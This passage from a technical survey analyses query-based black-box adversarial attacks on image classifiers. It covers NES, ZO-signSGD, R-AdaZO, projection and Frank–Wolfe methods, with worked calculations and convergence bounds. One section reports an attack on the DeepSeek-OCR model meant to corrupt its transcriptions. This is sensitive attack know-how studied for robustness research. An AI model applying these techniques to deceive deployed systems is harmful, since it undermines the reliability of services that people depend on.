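The sign step needs a calculation for each coordinate. Entry i of the estimate is ∂_i f plus an error with a standard deviation of about ‖∇f‖/√q. If the gradient is spread over many pixels and q is far below d, each ∂_i f is tiny beside that error. A Gaussian number with mean a and a much larger standard deviation s has an average sign of about √(2/π)·a/s. Coordinate i therefore contributes η√(2/π)(∂_i f)²√q/‖∇f‖ on average, and the sum over all coordinates is

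η√(2q/π)‖∇f‖.

| Step | l_2 length | First-order gain |
|---|---|---|
| Raw, −ηĝ | about η√(d/q)‖∇f‖ | η‖∇f‖² |
| l_2-normalised, −ηĝ/‖ĝ‖ | η | η√(q/d)‖∇f‖ |
| Sign, −η sign(ĝ) | η√d | η√(2q/π)‖∇f‖ |

With the same η on Inception-v3, the sign step gains 413 times as much as the l_2-normalised step but is 518 times as long in l_2 norm. It therefore gains 80% as much per unit of l_2 distance, so the normalised step is better under an l_2 budget.

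Under an l_∞ budget, the sign step gains nearly four times as much as scaling ĝ until its largest entry equals η. The largest of 268,203 Gaussian numbers is about 4.7 times the typical size, so scaling this way moves most pixels much less than the budget allows.

The formula for the sign step assumes that the gradient is spread across many pixels. With 50 directions, the gain is then 5.6η‖∇f‖, but it could not exceed η‖∇f‖ if the whole gradient were in a single pixel. Ilyas and colleagues examined the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images and found no strong concentration, whether they represented the images by pixels, wavelets or principal components.

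Curvature also limits the step size. With η = 0.01, a sign step moves the image an l_2 distance of 5.2. At L = 1, the smoothness bound allows curvature to raise the loss by 13 over such a step, while a gradient estimate from 50 directions lowers it by only 0.15. But if the loss curves in only 100 perpendicular directions, as in the earlier illustration, curvature raises it by at most about 0.005 on average. Sign steps of this size can work only because real losses curve much less than the bound allows.

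### The NES attack

The best-known attack of this kind comes from *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. Ilyas and colleagues take sign steps using the mirrored Gaussian estimator and clip each result back into the l_∞ ball. They tested the attack against Inception-v3 on 1,000 random ImageNet test images, each with a randomly chosen target class. They used a ball of radius ε = 0.05, a step size of 0.01, a population of 50 and μ = 0.001.

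The attack reached the target class on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries and a cap of one million. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, reports the same success rate with a mean of 24,780 queries. The mean is more than twice the median, which suggests that a minority of difficult images took a large share of the queries. One commercial image service charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries at the time, so the median attack would have cost about $28.

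The paper's text and pseudocode define the population size differently, so 50 could mean 25 directions and 50 queries per step, or 50 directions and 100 queries. The median of 11,550 queries fits the text slightly better, since it is exactly 231 steps of 50 queries but 115.5 steps of 100. At 50 queries per step, 10,000 queries allow 200 steps.

Five steps with the same sign take a pixel from its original value to the edge of the ball. But the gradient is estimated from so few directions that the signs are almost random, so a pixel moves back and forth and needs about 25 steps on average to reach the edge. Over 231 steps, each pixel moves a total of up to 2.31, or 46 times the budget, but most of that movement cancels out.

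### More directions or more steps?

With a fixed number of queries, the attacker can take many steps from rough estimates or fewer steps from better ones. Doubling the number of directions per estimate raises the gain of a sign step by a factor of √2 but halves the number of steps. If η stays the same, the total gain falls by a factor of √2, so by this calculation many rough steps are better.

Those extra steps also move the image further sideways, by a distance proportional to the square root of their number. If the attacker shortens the steps to compensate, taking more of them is neither better nor worse under the linear model, just as 20 raw steps from 50 directions matched one step from 1,000. The choice then depends on how quickly the gradient changes and how often pixels reach the edge.

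In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues chose the step size by grid search and found very different splits for the two budgets. The table compares the linear model, with an assumed gradient length of 2.7 and starting margin of 1, against their untargeted attacks on Inception-v3.

| Budget | Queries per step | η | Predicted gain per step | Predicted steps | Average steps in successful attacks |
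|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ | 100 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 7 | 17 |
| l_2 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.0035 | 286 | 294 |

The close agreement for l_2 is partly luck, because the gradient length is a rough average and the last column leaves out the 34.4% of images on which that attack failed. The model still gives the right order of magnitude in both cases, whereas the estimate based on the safe step was tens of thousands of queries.

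### Momentum

An attacker can also improve each step by reusing old estimates. Momentum replaces ĝ_t with a running average,

m_t = βm_{t−1} + (1 − β)ĝ_t,

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how long the average remembers. If the gradient did not change, this would multiply the variance by (1 − β)/(1 + β). At β = 0.9 that is 1/19, the same reduction as from 19 times as many directions, and it costs no queries.

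In practice the old estimates describe gradients at earlier points, and the cosine between successive gradients is only about 0.9. If that similarity shrinks by the same factor with every further step, momentum multiplies the cosine between the average and the current gradient by

√(1 − β²)/(1 − 0.9β).

This factor peaks at 2.3 when β = 0.9, which is equivalent to using about five times as many directions. At β = 0.99 it falls to 1.3 because the average contains too many outdated estimates.

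Momentum helps the whole attack less than it helps individual updates. With raw steps, it mostly spreads each estimate over several updates, and the image ends up in nearly the same place. With sign steps, each update is better aligned with the gradient, but successive updates share the same errors, so those errors cancel less. The text of the NES paper describes the attack as using momentum, but the printed update omits it and the list of settings gives no value for β.

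### Shrinking the step

A step of fixed length does not shrink with the gradient, so near a minimum the iterate keeps jumping from one side to the other. A method that seeks the exact minimum must therefore reduce η over time. An attack that stops as soon as f falls below zero often finishes before the jumping becomes a problem.

Step size matters more when a bad step can cut off the attacker's information. In a variant of NES for services that return scores only for the top few classes, Ilyas and colleagues start from an image of the target class and gradually move it towards the original image. If the target class drops out of the returned list, the attacker can no longer measure its score. The attack tries the largest permitted step first, then smaller ones, down to a set minimum, until the target class is back in the list. Each trial uses a query, but the attacker does not need to know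 L.

### ZO-signSGD

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019) analysed the sign step as a general optimisation method in *signSGD via Zeroth-Order Oracle* and named it ZO-signSGD. They adapted it from signSGD, a method for training neural networks with true gradients. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues argue in *SIGNSGD* that whether signs or plain gradients suit a problem depends on the geometry of its gradients, noise and curvature.

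The argument for taking signs is that it limits the damage from extreme errors. Liu and colleagues illustrate this by minimising ½‖x‖² while adding noise with a standard deviation of 100 to one coordinate. Sign steps converged much faster than plain steps, even with the step size tuned for each. This example favours sign steps, however, because the noise is confined to one coordinate, whereas errors from random directions are spread almost evenly over all the pixels. Taking signs cannot filter out such evenly spread noise, but it does stop one unusually large slope from producing an unusually long step.

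They then attacked one image from each class of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using ten queries per iteration. The table gives the average number of iterations to the first success, followed by the l_2 distortion.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw steps | 184, 2.345 | 302, 0.177 |
| ZO-signSGD | 103, 2.381 | 250, 0.208 |
| ZO-signSGD with majority vote | 151, 2.418 | 389, 0.219 |
| NES with sign steps | 227, 2.488 | 363, 0.235 |

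ZO-signSGD and NES take the same kind of step here, so the difference between them comes from the estimator. Ten queries give either nine forward differences or five central ones. Under the linear model, using five directions should take about 1.4 times as many steps as using nine. The measured ratio is 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on MNIST.

The majority-vote version combines only the signs of the directions' estimates, discarding the sizes of the slopes. For nine directions, the model predicts about 1.5 times as many steps, and the measured ratios are 1.47 and 1.56.

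The advantage over raw steps is less certain. Liu and colleagues used the same η for every method (0.05 on MNIST and 0.0005 on CIFAR-10), but the same η produces steps of very different lengths in different methods. Sharma and colleagues tuned η separately for each method when searching for single perturbations that would fool ten CIFAR-10 images at once. For the five images they show from one trial, ZO-signSGD took 5% to 16% longer than raw steps to succeed. (They label the reported counts as queries, but some are below the 100 queries that one iteration uses, so they are probably iterations.) In Liu and colleagues' 2020 primer, raw steps with projection typically reached a first success fastest on five ImageNet images.

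These are all small tests. In *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022), ZO-signSGD failed on 2.2% to 10.6% of images and used 687 to 927 queries on average on three ImageNet networks, so the method works at that scale.

Sign steps have a known weakness if the attacker keeps going after the first success. *ZO-AdaMM* (2019) reports that ZO-signSGD and NES finish with a high attack loss or a large distortion. Liu and colleagues' theory is consistent with this, since it guarantees convergence only to the neighbourhood of a solution. They show how a sign can be misleading with an error that is +1 nine times in ten and −10 otherwise, so its average is negative but its sign is usually positive. With Gaussian directions and exact slopes, though, each sign is more likely to be right than wrong, so this failure can occur only if the scores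 contain errors or μ is large enough for curvature to matter.

### R-AdaZO

Adaptive methods give each coordinate its own step size. Adam, which ZOO used, keeps running averages of the gradient estimates (m) and their squares (v), and moves each coordinate by ηm/√v. Dividing by √v should lengthen the steps in coordinates where the gradient is usually small. ZO-AdaMM does much the same with estimates from random directions.

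With few directions, however, v mostly measures noise. The error in each entry has a variance of about ‖∇f‖²/q, while a typical squared derivative is ‖∇f‖²/d. With 50 directions on Inception-v3, the variance is about 5,400 times the typical squared derivative. This makes v nearly the same for every pixel, so dividing by its square root only rescales the whole step.

In *Refining Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization at Ease*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce R-AdaZO, which changes one line of the algorithm to compute v from the squares of m instead of the squares of the raw estimates. Because m is an average, this cuts the noise in v by the same factor of (1 − β)/(1 + β). They also prove that a longer memory adds bias, which grows with the step size because older estimates come from points further away.

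In one experiment, each method was used to attack the same MNIST image five times. R-AdaZO needed an average of 2,900 iterations, compared with 15,500 for ZO-AdaMM and 15,600 for a version without momentum. Momentum alone therefore made almost no difference, as expected if it only spreads each estimate over several updates.

Part of R-AdaZO's advantage may come from longer steps. At β = 0.9, removing 18/19 of the noise from v makes √v about 4.4 times smaller, so the same η moves the image about 4.4 times as far. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that their steps are probably longer and count this as part of the benefit. But an attacker using ZO-AdaMM could take equally long steps by raising η, and the measured speed-up of 5.4 is not far above the 4.4-fold increase in step length. Their theory predicts a smaller gain, proportional to the fourth root of (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is about 2.1 at β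 = 0.9.

Qiu and colleagues later combined ZO-AdaMM and R-AdaZO, each separately, with an estimator that reuses earlier queries. The estimator made ZO-AdaMM 5.9 times as fast on an MNIST attack but helped R-AdaZO less, probably because R-AdaZO already removes some of the same noise.

Neither test shows whether the adaptive part of R-AdaZO would help on large images. With 50 directions and β = 0.9, the variance of the noise left in m on a 784-pixel MNIST digit is about as large as the typical squared derivative, so v can begin to reflect differences between pixels. On Inception-v3, the noise variance would still be about 280 times the typical squared derivative.

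## How does projection enforce the perturbation budget?

A step of fixed length takes no account of how far the image has already moved, so after enough steps the image can leave the norm ball. Projection moves it back to the nearest allowed point. For an allowed set S and a proposed image z, the Euclidean projection is

Π(z) = the x′ in S that minimises ‖x′ − z‖₂.

The norm balls used in attacks are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the ball stays inside it, so any point outside the ball has exactly one nearest point in it. Finding that point takes no queries, because the attacker already knows the original image and the budget.

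### A rule for each norm

Let the proposed change be w = z − x. Under an l_∞ budget, the attacker clips each entry of w to the interval from −ε to ε. If ε is 0.05, an entry of 0.08 becomes 0.05, while an entry of 0.02 stays the same. Under an l_2 budget, the attacker multiplies w by ε/‖w‖₂ whenever its length ‖w‖₂ exceeds ε, which shortens w but keeps its direction.

The l_1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) derives its projection by putting a price λ on each unit of l_1 norm and minimising

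½‖δ − w‖₂² + λ(‖δ‖₁ − ε).

Each coordinate can now be solved alone. If w_i is positive and larger than λ, the derivative δ_i − w_i + λ is zero at δ_i = w_i − λ. If w_i is smaller than λ in absolute value, the best δ_i is zero. This rule is called soft-thresholding:

δ_i = sign(w_i) max(|w_i| − λ, 0).

To find λ, the attacker sorts the changes by size. Suppose w = (0.3, 0.4, 0.05) and ε = 0.5. Taking an equal amount from all three would require λ = 0.083, which is more than the smallest change, 0.05, so the third change becomes zero. The other two must shrink by a total of 0.2, so λ is 0.1 and the projected change is (0.2, 0.3, 0).

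### Adding the pixel range

Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. With an l_∞ budget, both limits apply to each coordinate separately, so coordinate i must lie between max(0, x_i − ε) and min(1, x_i + ε). Clipping each coordinate to its interval gives the exact projection. Liang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that clipping to the ball and the pixel range one after the other, in either order, gives the same result.

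With an l_2 budget, the order of rescaling the change and clipping pixels to their valid range matters. Suppose a two-pixel image is (0.5, 0.9), the proposal is (0.8, 1.3) and the budget is 0.25. The proposed change is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, so rescaling halves it.

| Method | Result | Distance from original | Distance from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale, then clip | (0.65, 1.0) | 0.180 | 0.335 |
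| Clip, then rescale | (0.737, 0.979) | 0.250 | 0.327 |
| Exact projection | (0.729, 1.0) | 0.250 | 0.308 |

Rescaling first leaves more than a quarter of the budget unused, because clipping then reduces the second pixel's change without increasing the first pixel's to compensate. Clipping first uses the whole budget, but the rescaling then leaves the second pixel short of a limit it could have reached.

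Liang and colleagues show that both shortcuts always produce an allowed image. Clipping never moves a pixel further from its original value, since the original is within range, and rescaling a clipped image moves it in a straight line towards the original, so it stays within range. They found that clipping first usually comes much closer to the exact answer, and AutoAttack, a set of attacks for testing defences, uses that order.

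The exact projection is also fairly easy to compute. The attacker multiplies the proposed change by a factor s and then clips, choosing s so that the result uses the full budget. A program can find s by bisection. In the example, s is 0.764 instead of 0.5.

For l_1, Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, give an exact method that takes about as long as the ordinary l_1 projection. It subtracts λ from each change and caps the result at the room the pixel has left, choosing λ to allow for the caps. With an l_1 budget of 0.25 in the two-pixel example, soft-thresholding followed by clipping gives a change of (0.075, 0.1), which uses only 0.175 of the budget. The exact method gives (0.15, 0.1), which uses all of it.

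Earlier l_1 attacks projected onto the l_1 ball and then clipped to the pixel range, so they could not reach part of the allowed set. In white-box tests on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, projecting exactly onto the intersection of the ball and the pixel range strengthened almost every attack that Croce and Hein tried. The pixel range matters most for l_1 because l_1 budgets are much larger. Croce and Hein used 12, compared with standard values of 0.5 for l_2 and 8/255 for l_∞.

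### What projection costs a noisy attack

Projection also limits how much progress an attack can keep when its gradient estimates are poor. Suppose the image is already on the surface of an l_2 ball of radius ε and the attacker takes a step of length η. If the gradient is estimated from few directions, the step is almost perpendicular to the existing perturbation, so the new perturbation has length about √(ε² + η²). Rescaling it to length ε multiplies all of it by about 1 − η²/(2ε²), including the small part that lowers the loss.

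Each step adds about η√(q/d) along the gradient. If the gradient stays the same, the useful part of the change levels off where this gain equals the loss from rescaling, at

2ε²√(q/d)/η.

Ilyas and colleagues call 4 a typical budget. With their l_2 step size of 0.3 and five directions per step, the useful part levels off at 0.46, not far above the average distance of 0.37 that the white-box attack needed in the ZOO tests. This may be one reason their l_2 attack failed on a third of images. With a smaller η, the useful part levels off at a higher value, but the attack takes longer to approach it.

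### Probes outside the allowed set

Projecting each new image keeps the iterates in the allowed set, but the probes x + μu can still leave it. Inception-v3 images have n = 268,203 coordinates, so with μ = 0.001 the added term μu has an l_2 length of about 0.52, spread over all the coordinates. Gasnikov and colleagues note that the largest of n Gaussian numbers is about √(2 ln n), which is 5 for this n, so the largest change to any coordinate is about 0.005.

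A probe from the edge of an l_∞ ball of radius 0.05 exceeds the limit by at most about a tenth of the budget. From the surface of an l_2 ball of radius 4, a probe typically lands 4.03 from the original image, because its step is almost perpendicular to the existing perturbation. At μ = 0.01, which worked better against Random Noise Defense, the probe's largest coordinate change is 0.05 and its l_2 distance from the original image is 6.5.

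Intermediate images can usually leave the ball without harming the attack, because the budget applies to the final image. The pixel range is a stricter limit, because an ordinary image file cannot store a value above 1 on a 0-to-1 scale.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) project every probe onto both the norm ball and the pixel range. Their target, DeepSeek-OCR, transcribes an image of a page without returning any scores, so they base the loss on how closely the returned text matches the model's original transcription, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical text. Each gradient estimate uses central differences along four Gaussian directions.

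Projecting the probes affects the unbiasedness proof in the same way as clipping them to the pixel range. The proof still holds, but for the loss after projection,

F(z) = f(Π(z)),

so the estimator is unbiased for ∇F_μ, which generally differs from ∇f_μ near the edge of the allowed set.

For an l_∞ ball and a nearly linear loss, entry i of ∇F_μ is the true derivative multiplied by the probability that the probe leaves coordinate i strictly between its limits. A coordinate far from both limits keeps its full derivative, while one at a limit keeps about half. On a scanned page, most pixels are white and so at a limit. The average estimate still points in a direction that increases the loss, because none of these factors is negative.

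The projected probes are no longer mirror images of each other, so central differences no longer cancel the curvature terms within each pair. A loss based on text also changes in jumps, so the halving is only a rough guide, although the estimator remains unbiased for ∇F_μ.

The halving probably did little harm in this attack. Sun and colleagues update the image using Adam with a learning rate of 0.03, and their main budget is 8/255, or 0.031. Adam's first step moves each coordinate by almost the full learning rate, so most coordinates are near the edge of the ball from the second iteration on. The derivatives for these coordinates then shrink by a similar factor, and Adam largely cancels this shrinkage when it rescales the step.

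The attack failed on all nine English pages in the pilot test, where success meant a similarity of 0.05 or less. Attempts to make the model return chosen text for Chinese pages left its output unchanged. On one demonstration page outside the formal test, the model began repeating itself and its output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters, with a similarity of 0.057. Each attack could use at most 181 queries, enough for 80 random directions, so the failures are more likely due to too few queries than to projecting the probes, though Sun and colleagues did not test unprojected probes.

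They also point out that projection enforces the budget only on the image before JPEG compression. Their system saves each image as a JPEG before the model reads it, and the compression can push a pixel's change beyond ε again.

### When coordinates have different step sizes

ZO-AdaMM divides each coordinate's step by √v_i, a measure of how large its gradient estimates have been. This is the same as taking ordinary gradient steps in stretched coordinates, y_i = v_i^{1/4} x_i. The projection has to use the stretched coordinates too, which means minimising

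Σ_i √v_i (x′_i − z_i)².

This is a Mahalanobis distance, a weighted version of the ordinary one. Moving back costs more along coordinates with large gradients.

*ZO-AdaMM* gives an example in which Euclidean projection stops the method from making progress. The task is to minimise −2x_1 − x_2 subject to |x_1 + x_2| ≤ 1, starting from (0.5, 0.5). In the simplest version of the method, the scaled step is a sign step, which raises both coordinates by the same amount α. Projection then returns (0.5 + α, 0.5 + α) to the nearest allowed point, which is (0.5, 0.5), so the method never leaves its starting point. A better allowed point exists, since moving to (0.6, 0.4) lowers the function from −1.5 to −1.6.

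The gradient is (−2, −1), so the weighted distance counts squared movement in x_1 twice as heavily as in x_2. The projection lands on (0.5 + α/3, 0.5 − α/3), which is (0.6, 0.4) when α = 0.3. The paper calls this an l_1 constraint, but the region it defines is an endless strip on which the function has no minimum. On a true l_1 ball, |x_1| + |x_2| ≤ 1, ordinary projection still gets stuck at (0.5, 0.5), while weighted projection leads to the minimum at (1, 0).

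This problem cannot arise when the only limits are an l_∞ budget and the pixel range, because each coordinate then has its own interval, and clipping to it gives the nearest point whatever the weights. With an l_2 budget the weights matter, and the projected change is √v_i w_i/(√v_i + λ), with λ chosen to meet the budget. But when the attacker uses few directions on a large image, v is nearly the same for every pixel, so the weighted and unweighted projections almost agree.

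The paper tested the method on 100 ImageNet images, using ten random directions per iteration and 1,000 iterations. All four methods in the table minimised a weighted sum of the attack loss and the squared l_2 distortion, and clipped pixel values to their range. Mirror descent replaces the squared distance in the projected update with another measure of distance.

| Method | Success | Iterations to first success | Squared l_2 distortion at first success |
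|---|---|---|---|
| NES with sign steps | 82% | 229 | 82.8 |
| Raw steps with projection | 78% | 112 | 60.3 |
| Mirror descent | 76% | 198 | 35.1 |
| ZO-AdaMM | 78% | 197 | 23.8 |

ZO-AdaMM found much smaller changes, though it was not the fastest. It also did best at finding a single change to fool the classifier on 100 images at once, succeeding on 84% of them, compared with 74% for NES. The pixel range was the only hard limit here, so both kinds of projection reduce to the same clip. Ordinary projection therefore cannot explain why NES finished with such large distortions, although the paper suggests it may.

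### Penalties instead of a limit

A distortion penalty, which ZOO also used, treats the size of the change as a cost. Suppose the margin starts at 1 and falls by 2.7 per unit of l_2 distance r, so that the attack succeeds at r = 0.37. The attacker then minimises

r² + c·max(1 − 2.7r, 0).

If c is below about 0.27, the minimum is at r = 1.35c, which is too small a change for the attack to succeed. With any larger c, the minimum is at r = 0.37, the smallest change that works. A projected attack succeeds with any budget above 0.37, but it doesn't favour smaller changes within the ball.

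The attacker can compute the penalty's gradient, 2(x′ − x), exactly without querying the model. Choosing c can take many queries, however, because each value the attacker tries may require another attack.

The better approach depends on whether the attacker cares about distortion below the budget. In Liu and colleagues' l_∞ attacks on a photograph of a cannon, raw steps with projection succeeded after 150 queries, with an l_2 distortion of 87.7. ZO-AdaMM took 1,710 queries but reduced the distortion to 5.7. An attacker who only has to stay within the l_∞ budget would choose the first method.

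An attacker using a penalty can also avoid clipping by writing each pixel as a scaled tanh of a new variable, which can take any value without the pixel leaving its range. In the ZO-AdaMM tests, this version succeeded on 81% of images with a squared distortion of 28.6, similar to the result with clipping. However, a nearly white or black pixel hardly changes when its variable does.

### Frank–Wolfe steps

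Frank–Wolfe methods keep the hard limit but never step outside the ball. At each iteration, the attacker finds the point v_t in the ball that would lower the loss most if the loss were linear, and moves a fraction γ of the way towards it:

x_{t+1} = (1 − γ)x_t + γv_t.

The ball is convex and contains both x_t and v_t, so it also contains every point between them. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) applies this update to black-box attacks, using central-difference gradient estimates and momentum. If m_t is the running average of the estimates, then v_t is x − ε sign(m_t) for an l_∞ ball and x − εm_t/‖m_t‖₂ for an l_2 ball.

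These formulas ignore the pixel range, so the attacker must still clip after each step. With an l_∞ budget, the attacker could avoid this clipping by choosing each entry of v_t from the ends of the combined interval, max(0, x_i − ε) and min(1, x_i + ε).

For l_∞, the total change δ_t = x_t − x follows

δ_{t+1} = (1 − γ)δ_t − γε sign(m_t).

The Frank–Wolfe attack's perturbation is a weighted average of past sign steps of size ε. A pixel whose steps keep changing sign therefore stays near its original value, while under PGD it would move across the whole allowed interval. In white-box tests on ImageNet with a budget of 0.05, the attack's average distortion was 0.019, compared with 0.049 for PGD.

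The same averaging gradually erases progress. Without momentum and with a constant gradient, the expected gain cannot exceed that of a single sign step of size ε, ε√(2q/π)‖∇f‖. With 25 directions, a budget of 0.05 and a gradient of length 2.7, the margin would fall by only 0.54. Momentum at β = 0.9 would raise this to about 2.3, because each sign would come from a much better estimate. Momentum therefore matters more here than in an attack with raw steps.

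Chen, Zhou and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 MNIST images with a budget of 0.3 and on 250 ImageNet images with a budget of 0.05, allowing up to 50,000 queries per image. The table gives the success rate, then the average number of queries in successful attacks.

| Attack | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| NES with projection | 96.8%, 3,871 | 88.0%, 23,065 |
| Bandit | 86.1%, 2,020 | 72.0%, 18,295 |
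| Frank–Wolfe, directions from a sphere | 99.9%, 1,084 | 97.2%, 14,431 |
| Frank–Wolfe, Gaussian directions | 99.9%, 1,095 | 98.4%, 14,532 |

They attribute the improvement to avoiding projection, but their white-box results suggest that momentum accounts for much of it. On ImageNet, PGD needed 8.7 iterations on average, a version of PGD with momentum needed 5.0, and Frank–Wolfe needed 4.8. The black-box comparison does not separate the two effects.

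Momentum may be less useful in white-box attacks, where the gradient is exact. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) compared attacks on three types of model and two datasets, and found that plain Frank–Wolfe lowered accuracy more than either PGD or Frank–Wolfe with momentum. The paper suggests that the more elaborate versions made their changes too sparse. Momentum may still help in black-box attacks, where it can average out the error from estimating gradients along random directions.

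## What does the convergence theory guarantee?

A convergence theorem gives an upper bound on the number of steps or queries a method needs to reach a given accuracy on any loss in a stated class. Most such theorems for zeroth-order methods are proved by adding up the progress guaranteed at each step. The bound depends on the shape of the loss, the set the image must stay in, and how accuracy is measured.

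### Smooth losses

With one Gaussian direction, exact slopes and a step size of 1/(L(d + 2)), each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L(d + 2)) on average. The loss can't fall below its lowest value f*, so the average falls over T steps add up to at most f(x_0) − f*. Rearranging gives

(1/T) Σ E‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ 2L(d + 2)(f(x_0) − f*)/T.

The attacker needs at most 2L(d + 2)(f(x_0) − f*)/r² steps to bring the average squared gradient down to r². With the true gradient, the factor d + 2 becomes 1.

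This bound applies to an average over all the steps, and the attacker can't see which image had the smallest gradient. In *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, Ghadimi and Lan (2013) solved this by returning an image picked at random from the whole run. With a constant step size, the expected squared gradient at that image equals the average.

For Inception-v3, we again use L = 1 and a starting gradient of length 2.7. A margin computed from probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so it can fall by at most 2. Reducing the gradient to a tenth of its starting length could therefore take 15 million steps and 29 million queries, compared with 55 steps for a white-box attacker. After 10,000 queries, the theorem only limits the typical gradient length to about 15. This is more than five times the starting length, so the bound is uninformative for an ordinary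 attack budget.

### Convex losses

If the loss is convex, a small gradient also means a loss close to the minimum. For a minimiser at distance R, convexity gives f(x) − f* ≤ R‖∇f(x)‖. Substituting this into the one-step fall shows that a gap of h to the minimum shrinks by at least h²/(2L(d + 2)R²) per step on average. After T steps the expected gap is at most

2L(d + 2)R²/T,

as long as the image never gets further than R from the minimiser.

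Nesterov and Spokoiny proved a bound of the same order without that condition. Their basic method reaches a target accuracy ε₀ in about dLR²/ε₀ queries. An accelerated version, which uses a form of momentum, needs about

d√(LR²/ε₀).

If we ignore constants and set L = 1, R = 4 and ε₀ = 0.1, these bounds come to 43 million and 3.4 million queries on Inception-v3.

Gasnikov and colleagues warn that readers often misread the accelerated rate. After k queries, the accelerated method's error is of order d²LR²/k², with d squared as well as k, compared with dLR²/k for the basic method, so acceleration improves the bound only when k exceeds d. With fewer than d queries, both expressions are larger than LR², while smoothness alone guarantees that the starting gap is at most LR²/2.

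### Is the factor d unavoidable?

A gradient contains d numbers and a score only one, which suggests but doesn't prove that replacing a gradient takes about d queries. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single exact value can mix information about every coordinate, and that a method can combine several values to extract it. An earlier lower bound, in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013), covers problems where each pair of values depends on a fresh random sample. The proof relies on that randomness, so it doesn't apply to a classifier that always returns the same scores for the same input.

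The answer for exact values came in 2026. In their survey of Nesterov's work, Gasnikov and colleagues give the lower bound for smooth convex losses as

Ω(d · min{d, √(LR²/ε₀)})

queries, where Ω means "at least a constant times". It applies to any method that uses only exact values and reaches accuracy ε₀ with probability at least 2/3, including randomised methods. When ε₀ is between LR²/d² and LR²/32, the bound matches the accelerated method's rate up to a constant. In that range, no method can avoid the factor d on every smooth convex loss.

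Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues give the proof in *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* (2026). They allow the method to query any point, with unlimited precision and computation. Their hard cases are quadratic functions with a random matrix of second derivatives. Each query reveals one linear equation in the entries of that matrix, but finding the minimum requires knowing how the matrix's inverse acts on a vector. They show that too few equations leave too much uncertainty about the inverse. *Near-Optimal Deterministic Exact-Value Complexity for Smooth Convex Optimization* (2026) gives a related result for deterministic methods.

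As the required accuracy increases, the lower bound stops growing once it reaches order d². This order is correct for quadratics, because (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 function values determine every coefficient, and the minimum can then be found by algebra. On Inception-v3, this method would take 36 billion queries, which is too many for a practical attack.

The constants matter at the accuracies an attacker might want. Dorn and colleagues' full theorem requires at least

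max{5d/16, (d/4096) · min{d, √(LR²/ε₀)}}

queries. The second term is larger only when ε₀ is below about LR²/1,600,000. At moderate accuracy the proven minimum is therefore 5d/16, or about 83,800 queries on Inception-v3. The successful NES attacks with an l_∞ budget averaged 1,735. There is no contradiction, since the theorem concerns getting close to the minimum on the hardest loss in the class, but it does show that those attacks succeeded because their losses, or their goals, were much easier.

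The pattern is similar for convex losses that are only Lipschitz. A method that uses gradients needs about M²R²/ε₀² queries, where M is the Lipschitz constant, and a method that uses only loss values needs about d times as many. Zhang and colleagues prove that this factor of d is also unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors, when ε₀ is at least of order MR/√d.

### Why l_1 geometry reduces the factor

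The factor d assumes that the Euclidean norm measures the distance to the minimiser. Suppose instead that a minimiser lies within l_1 distance R_1 of the start. Dorn and colleagues show that, up to logarithms and in a suitable range of accuracies, the required number of queries is then

√d · √(LR_1²/ε₀).

An accelerated form of mirror descent achieves this rate. It still probes along random directions from the Euclidean sphere, but it measures movement in a way suited to the l_1 norm, so its analysis depends on the largest entry of the gradient estimate instead of its Euclidean length. The squared length of a one-direction estimate is about d‖∇f‖², while its largest squared entry is about 2 ln(d)‖∇f‖². For Inception-v3, d is 268,203 and 2 ln(d) is about 25.

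The gain depends on how many coordinates have to change. If the minimiser differs from the starting point in only k coordinates, by the same amount in each, then R_1 = √k R and the new bound is √(dk) · √(LR²/ε₀). On Inception-v3, k = 100 reduces the factor from d = 268,203 to about 5,200, while k = d leaves it unchanged. The new bound could therefore help sparse attacks, but not an l_∞ attack that alters nearly every pixel.

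### What projection adds

At the best point in a norm ball, the gradient is usually not zero, because the loss would keep falling if the image could leave the ball. Theorems for projected methods therefore replace the gradient with the gradient mapping,

G(x) = (x − Π(x − η∇f(x)))/η.

G(x) is how far a projected step moves the image, divided by the step size. If the step stays inside the ball, G(x) is the ordinary gradient. If projection cancels the whole step, G(x) is zero and the point is stationary.

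In the worked example, f(x) = x_1² + 3x_2, suppose the attacker has an l_∞ budget of 0.1 around (1, 0). The best allowed point is (0.9, −0.1), where the gradient is (1.8, 3). A step from there with η = 0.1 moves to (0.72, −0.4), and clipping returns it to (0.9, −0.1). The gradient mapping is therefore zero at that point, although the gradient has length about 3.5.

With exact gradients and η = 1/L, each projected step lowers the loss by at least ‖G‖²/(2L), and these decreases can be summed as before. With estimated gradients and no projection, the error in the estimate averages out of the first-order change in the loss. But projection isn't linear, so the average of the projected points is no longer the projection of the average point before projection.

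Ghadimi, Lan and Zhang (2013), in *Mini-batch Stochastic Approximation Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Composite Optimization*, handled this by averaging m estimates per step. With η = 1/(2L), after N steps their bound on the expected squared gradient mapping is

8L(f(x_0) − f*)/N + 6σ²/m,

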